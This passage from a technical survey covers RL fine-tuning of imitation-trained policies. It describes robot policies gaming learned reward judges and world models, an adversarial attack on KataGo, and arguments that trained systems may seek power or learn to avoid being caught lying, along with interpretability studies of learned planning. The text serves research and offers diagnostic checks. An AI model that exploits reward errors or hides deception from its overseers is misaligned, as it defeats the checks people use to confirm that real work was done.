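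The rule predicted correctly for all nine sets of training runs, which covered both tasks, and seven of those predictions came before training. Applying the rule took 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run took 5,040.

The fix was to remove the reward for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the simulator put every object the instruction had not named back in its original place and rendered the images again. Robometer scored those images, and the average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19. In new training runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Withholding the reward whenever another drawer moved did not work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The fix needs a simulator during training, though the resulting policies also worked better on the real robot.

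General vision-language models make cruder mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave this attempt 5 out of 5, but gave only 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a vision-language model's rewards for an assembly task earned increasing predicted reward but never completed the task.

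False successes do the most damage when real ones are rare. If a policy succeeds in 5% of attempts and the judge recognizes every success but also accepts 5% of failures, almost half of the rewarded attempts are failures. In *VLAW* (2026), asking the judge for a plain yes or no produced too many false successes, and accepting an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 80% greatly reduced their number in a sample of 40. A stricter threshold can reject real successes, but early in training that may be the smaller problem.

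### Success that exists only in the world model

A policy can also exploit the errors of a learned world model, as Chang and colleagues' analysis of GRPO showed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, but derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can be avoided.

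In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that their policy's success rate on LIBERO kept rising inside the world model but lagged behind in the physics simulator, which was the target environment. This gap is the typical sign that RL fine-tuning in a world model is going wrong. The policy had moved away from the behavior the world model was trained on, so they collected 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and retrained the world model on them.

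| Attempts used to train the world model | Average success on two LIBERO suites |
|---|---|
| None (the clone) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the clone | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the clone | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the clone and 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5% |

With the same amount of data, using fresh attempts by the improved policy gave a result 5 points higher than using extra attempts by the clone. Jiang and colleagues also started some imagined attempts just before the critical moment, so that the world model had fewer steps in which to make errors. Leaving this out lowered the final figure to 79.7%.

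*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead reduced the reward for doubtful predictions. A separate network gave each imagined video a score $H$ for how unreliable it looked, and the reward $R$ became $(1-\alpha H)R$. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $H=0.5$, for example, a success earns 0.85 instead of 1. On three LIBERO suites, average success was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of *WoVR* whose world model stayed fixed. On a real robot, *HaWMPO* succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and the fixed-model *WoVR* in 29, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

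Before starting reinforcement learning, a team can check whether the world model ranks policies correctly. *WoVR+* (2026) compared two policies on three tasks, with 120 attempts in the world model and 120 on the robot for each policy on each task, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of success rates. This is encouraging, but a world model can rank policies well and still overestimate all of them. The test was also done before reinforcement learning, which can find and exploit the model's errors, so it is worth repeating as the policy changes.

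### Weaknesses that self-play does not find

The rules of a game identify the winner correctly, but a policy trained by self-play only has to beat the opponents it meets in training. The Go program KataGo had a weakness that years of self-play had not removed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo and trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go badly.

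In the most effective attack, called cyclic, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

KataGo probably misjudged rings of stones because self-play rarely produced them in positions where the mistake would lose the game. Imitation cannot have been the cause, since KataGo did not start from human games. Starting from human games might not have helped either, because people seldom form such rings.

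*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of the cyclic attack, repeatedly training against new attackers, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended version, mostly with other forms of the cyclic attack. Go should be a favorable case for robustness, because the programs play far better than people on average and becoming robust need not reduce their ordinary strength. The failures suggest that training against known attacks can correct a program's play in particular positions without teaching it the general principle.

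A high Elo rating is therefore no evidence that a policy lacks such weaknesses. A better test is to freeze the policy and train an opponent against it, or to have skilled people play against it repeatedly, as the professionals did with ROA-Star. A robotics team can similarly search for starting scenes that make its policy fail.

### Symptoms and checks

The last two rows cover problems from earlier sections, which FORCE's warm-up stage addressed and FluxVLA's long training run may have shown.

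| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls early and does not recover | Later skills are decaying | Start test attempts from saved later situations |
| The new task improves but old tasks get worse | The policy has moved too far from the clone | Track the KL divergence and retest old tasks |
| Success in one attempt rises, but success in any of eight falls | The policy has narrowed to one method | Count the different methods among the successes |
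| The learned reward rises faster than real success | The policy is exploiting the judge's errors | Label a sample by hand, and separate out wrong-object failures |
| Success rises in the world model but not in reality | The policy is exploiting the world model's errors | Test the current policy in reality and retrain the model on those attempts |
| The policy beats its earlier versions but loses to unusual play | Self-play left a weakness | Train an opponent against the frozen policy |
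| Success drops as soon as practice begins | The critic misjudges new situations | Compare its predictions with the results of the clone's own attempts |
| Success peaks and then declines | Too much training, or chance | Save checkpoints and compare them on separate scenes |

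## Whether outcome training makes an imitator plan by consequences

AlphaGo worked out the consequences of its moves using a search that DeepMind built into it. AlphaStar and most of the robot policies have no search, and a network turns each situation directly into an action. RL fine-tuning selects actions by their results during training, but the finished policy need not predict results when it acts, and may only have acquired better habits.

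The difference matters in arguments about AI risk because a policy with only habits can repeat harmful behavior that training rewarded, while one that plans can also find harmful methods it has never tried. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the danger that advanced AI systems will seek power over people because power helps with almost any goal. That reasoning applies to systems capable of what Carlsmith calls agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to predict the effects of actions and choosing actions whose results score well against the system's objectives. Planning alone does not make a system dangerous in this sense, since AlphaGo plans with a model that covers only the Go board.

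A system counts as planning if it does something close enough to planning that describing it that way predicts its behavior, even if it doesn't run a recognized planning algorithm. Arranging a trip to another city is planning, unlike the reflex of pulling a hand off a hot stove. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar plans in this sense.

Writing out a plan doesn't show that a model plans by consequences either. A language model can write an excellent business plan on request without using it to pursue anything, which supports the objection that systems trained on human data only repeat the form of human plans. But Carlsmith adds that such a model might plan internally while it writes, and that its output need not reveal this. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to check whether it is planning.

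### Habits, plans and copied plans

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), notes that random actions almost never achieve anything impressive. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice for how a capable system finds actions that do, consequentialism and imitation. A consequentialist system has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. Byrnes considers consequentialism the main product of reinforcement learning and planning algorithms, and expects it to make a system ruthless by default. For example, training meant to teach the system that lying is bad would instead teach it that getting caught is bad. An imitative system predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same, so by default it also copies human restraint.

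Even if outcome training pushes a policy toward planning, a large gain from that training doesn't show that the policy has started to plan. In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time solves it about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time, although it only chooses more reliably among steps it already knew.

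Outcome training may instead produce well-tuned reactions. The REINFORCE update doesn't require a network to predict what happens next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) describe how a network might play a knight fork, which attacks two pieces at once, because of the pattern on the board and without representing any later move.

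Copying people who plan may also produce planning. A person's next action depends on their goal, so a network may have to infer the goal to predict the action well. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. A comment on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* gives the example of a model trained on human text, which may continue "I'm cold" with putting on a coat. Once the model can use tools, the same prediction can become a goal-seeking action.

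Theory suggests one way this could fail. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2026) analyzes planning as a problem on a graph and finds that supervised training can produce spurious solutions based on what tends to occur together in the examples, while reinforcement learning reaches correct planning mainly through exploration.

### Planning in a network trained by reward alone

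In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC on 900,000 four-box levels using model-free reinforcement learning, which gives the network neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching ahead. The network had no demonstrations to copy. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost a little for every step, so the reward was more detailed than a single score for the outcome.

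DRC solved 99% of new levels, and its behavior looked like planning. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance dropped by only 3.5%. When Guez and colleagues made it wait a few steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, whereas a fixed reaction to the board would not improve with waiting.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a network of this design. Probes are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted from which side the agent would next enter it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. The predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate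 when the network had extra time. In some levels, the network first formed a blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity directly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activity to represent the long route as the plan. Altering the last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For box-pushing routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The represented plans therefore helped determine what the agent did.

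The evidence is mixed on whether the network compares alternatives. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no sign that the network evaluated several plans and picked the best, and concluded with low confidence that it does not. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of the mechanism:

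- Particular parts of the network's memory represent future pushes in each direction.
- Learned weights extend a route forward from a box and backward from a target.
- Negative signals from walls travel back along a blocked route and erase it.
- When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Erasing what these parts of the memory had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining parts. The weights that extend a route also encode where each push moves a box, so they are part of a learned model of the game.

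This seems close enough to planning to meet Carlsmith's standard, at least within Sokoban. The network's goal differs slightly from the reward. The reward included a penalty for each step, but the later study found that the network does not represent the length of a route. It takes whichever route connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one.

An agent can therefore learn to plan from reward alone, without a planner to imitate. But Sokoban strongly favors planning, because every level has a new layout and mistakes can be permanent. DRC also suits the task, because its memory is laid out like the board and it does several rounds of processing before each move. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

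### Look-ahead in a network trained to copy a search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with search, as AlphaGo did. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network had learned by behavior cloning, with searches run by an earlier version of the program as the demonstrations. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), its policy was trained to match the share of the search's visits that went to each move in a position.

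Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. They replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing middle-layer activity on the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. A probe identified where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

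The study covered positions chosen for their difficulty and followed a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Cruz also found evidence that the network represents alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. The effects varied greatly with the type of position.

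Leela's network is evidence that copying a planner can teach look-ahead, even when the training data contain only the results of the planning. It is weaker evidence that copying people can do the same, because a search's visit counts show how promising several moves looked, while a human game shows only the move the player chose. The part of the network that feeds the policy also learned to predict who would win, so training on outcomes may have helped produce the look-ahead.

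A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers favored the right move but its final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one, even though the look-ahead mechanism still worked. When they changed the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training targets did not favor the cautious moves, because the kind of search the network was trained to copy would have put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. A cloned robot policy might likewise compute a good action but output a habitual one from its demonstrations.

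None of these studies compares a clone with the same network after RL fine-tuning. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC networks to imitate an expert Sokoban policy, but they measured how well the networks predicted the expert's moves and did not test them for planning. Someone could apply the probes and interventions to such a clone before and after fine-tuning it with RL. Comparing it with a second copy that got the same amount of extra imitation training instead would show how much of any change came from the reward.

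### Why recovery is not enough

A policy can recover from a mistake without looking ahead if it has trained on similar mistakes, even though finding another way to the goal looks like planning. Xiao and colleagues' robot learned to free a cube from a corner by imitation alone, using recordings that included such positions.

A reactive policy can act on stored estimates of how well each action works:

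$$a=\arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

A policy that plans one step ahead predicts the next situation $s'$ and then evaluates it:

$$a=\arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

$P$ is its model of what each action does. When both policies have accurate estimates and conditions match those in training, they choose the same actions, so even if an agent recovers every time, we can't tell which policy it is using.

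An agent that relies on stored estimates of how well each action works behaves differently from a planner when the effects of actions change. Suppose that during practice, pulling a stuck cube to the left worked 90% of the time and lifting it worked 60% of the time. Someone then puts a barrier on the left. The agent with stored estimates will still favor pulling left until enough failures correct them. A planner with a good model of barriers would predict the failure and lift the cube on its first try.

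### A test that separates planning from practiced recovery

A suitable test makes the practiced correction fail and requires the policy to work out another. Several details determine whether the result means anything:

- The policy must already be able to perform the new correction in other settings. Otherwise, it might fail for lack of skill, not lack of planning.
- The obstacle must be visible before the policy acts, so that it could predict the failure.
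- Only the first attempt should count, with no training in between. A policy that tries movements at random will eventually find one that works.
- The combination of mistake and obstacle must be absent from the demonstrations and from practice.
- Some scenes should contain the same obstacle in a harmless place. They catch a policy that has simply learned to take a detour whenever it sees something unusual.

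The predictions for the stuck cube are as follows:

| Scene | Practiced reaction | Detour at any obstacle | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | Pulls left | Pulls left | Pulls left |
| Barrier on the left | Pulls left and fails | Lifts | Lifts |
| Barrier that blocks nothing | Pulls left | Lifts | Pulls left |

The test is stronger if the right correction varies between scenes. If only one of four possible corrections works in each scene, a policy that guesses would succeed in 5 of 20 scenes on average, and in 12 or more only about once in a thousand such tests. To find out what outcome training added, a team would test three policies in the same scenes: the clone, the RL policy, and a policy trained further on human corrections.

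Bush and colleagues give similar examples from Sokoban, where the network plans in levels whose walls appear and disappear, which did not happen in training. The examples do not show how often it succeeds, but together with the interventions on the network's plans, they make it unlikely that the network is purely reactive.

Even a careful version of the test can mislead. A policy might pass without planning, by reacting to a general pattern it learned from many kinds of obstacle. It might also fail despite planning, because its model of the obstacle is wrong or a habit overrides the plan, as in the chess puzzles. Probes and interventions can help distinguish these cases.

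### What the robot results show

The robot experiments do not include such a test. In Liu, Gao and colleagues' simulation, the RL policy succeeded much more often than the clone when the object moved during the attempt. But the policy could succeed by seeing the object's new position and reaching for it. The experiment therefore shows that the policy reacted better to disturbance, but not whether it predicted anything.

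New movements also do not show whether a policy plans by consequences. SimpleVLA-RL's policy learned to push a can instead of grasping it, and the RL Token policy learned to wiggle a plug into its port. Training had rewarded both movements for their consequences many times before the final tests, so the finished policies could have been using them as habits.

Q-Planning chooses actions by their predicted results, scoring a clone's proposals before the robot moves. But its designers built that step in, as DeepMind built search into AlphaGo, so Q-Planning is not evidence that a network learns to plan by itself.

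Some results suggest that outcome training does not improve planning in general. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* found that PPO barely changed π0.5's success when the researchers swapped objects or changed the task. A policy that planned toward the instructed goal should have handled at least some of these changes better. But the training scenes were fixed, whereas Sokoban's levels changed constantly, which made memorized solutions much less useful. Outcome training may therefore lead to planning only when memorized solutions stop working.

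The closest existing robot test is the hardest level of LIBERO-Recover, where the robot has to clear an obstacle first. Its published results cover only policies without RL fine-tuning. A good first experiment would be to compare a cloned policy with its RL-tuned successor in those scenes, if neither had been trained to clear obstacles in that setting.
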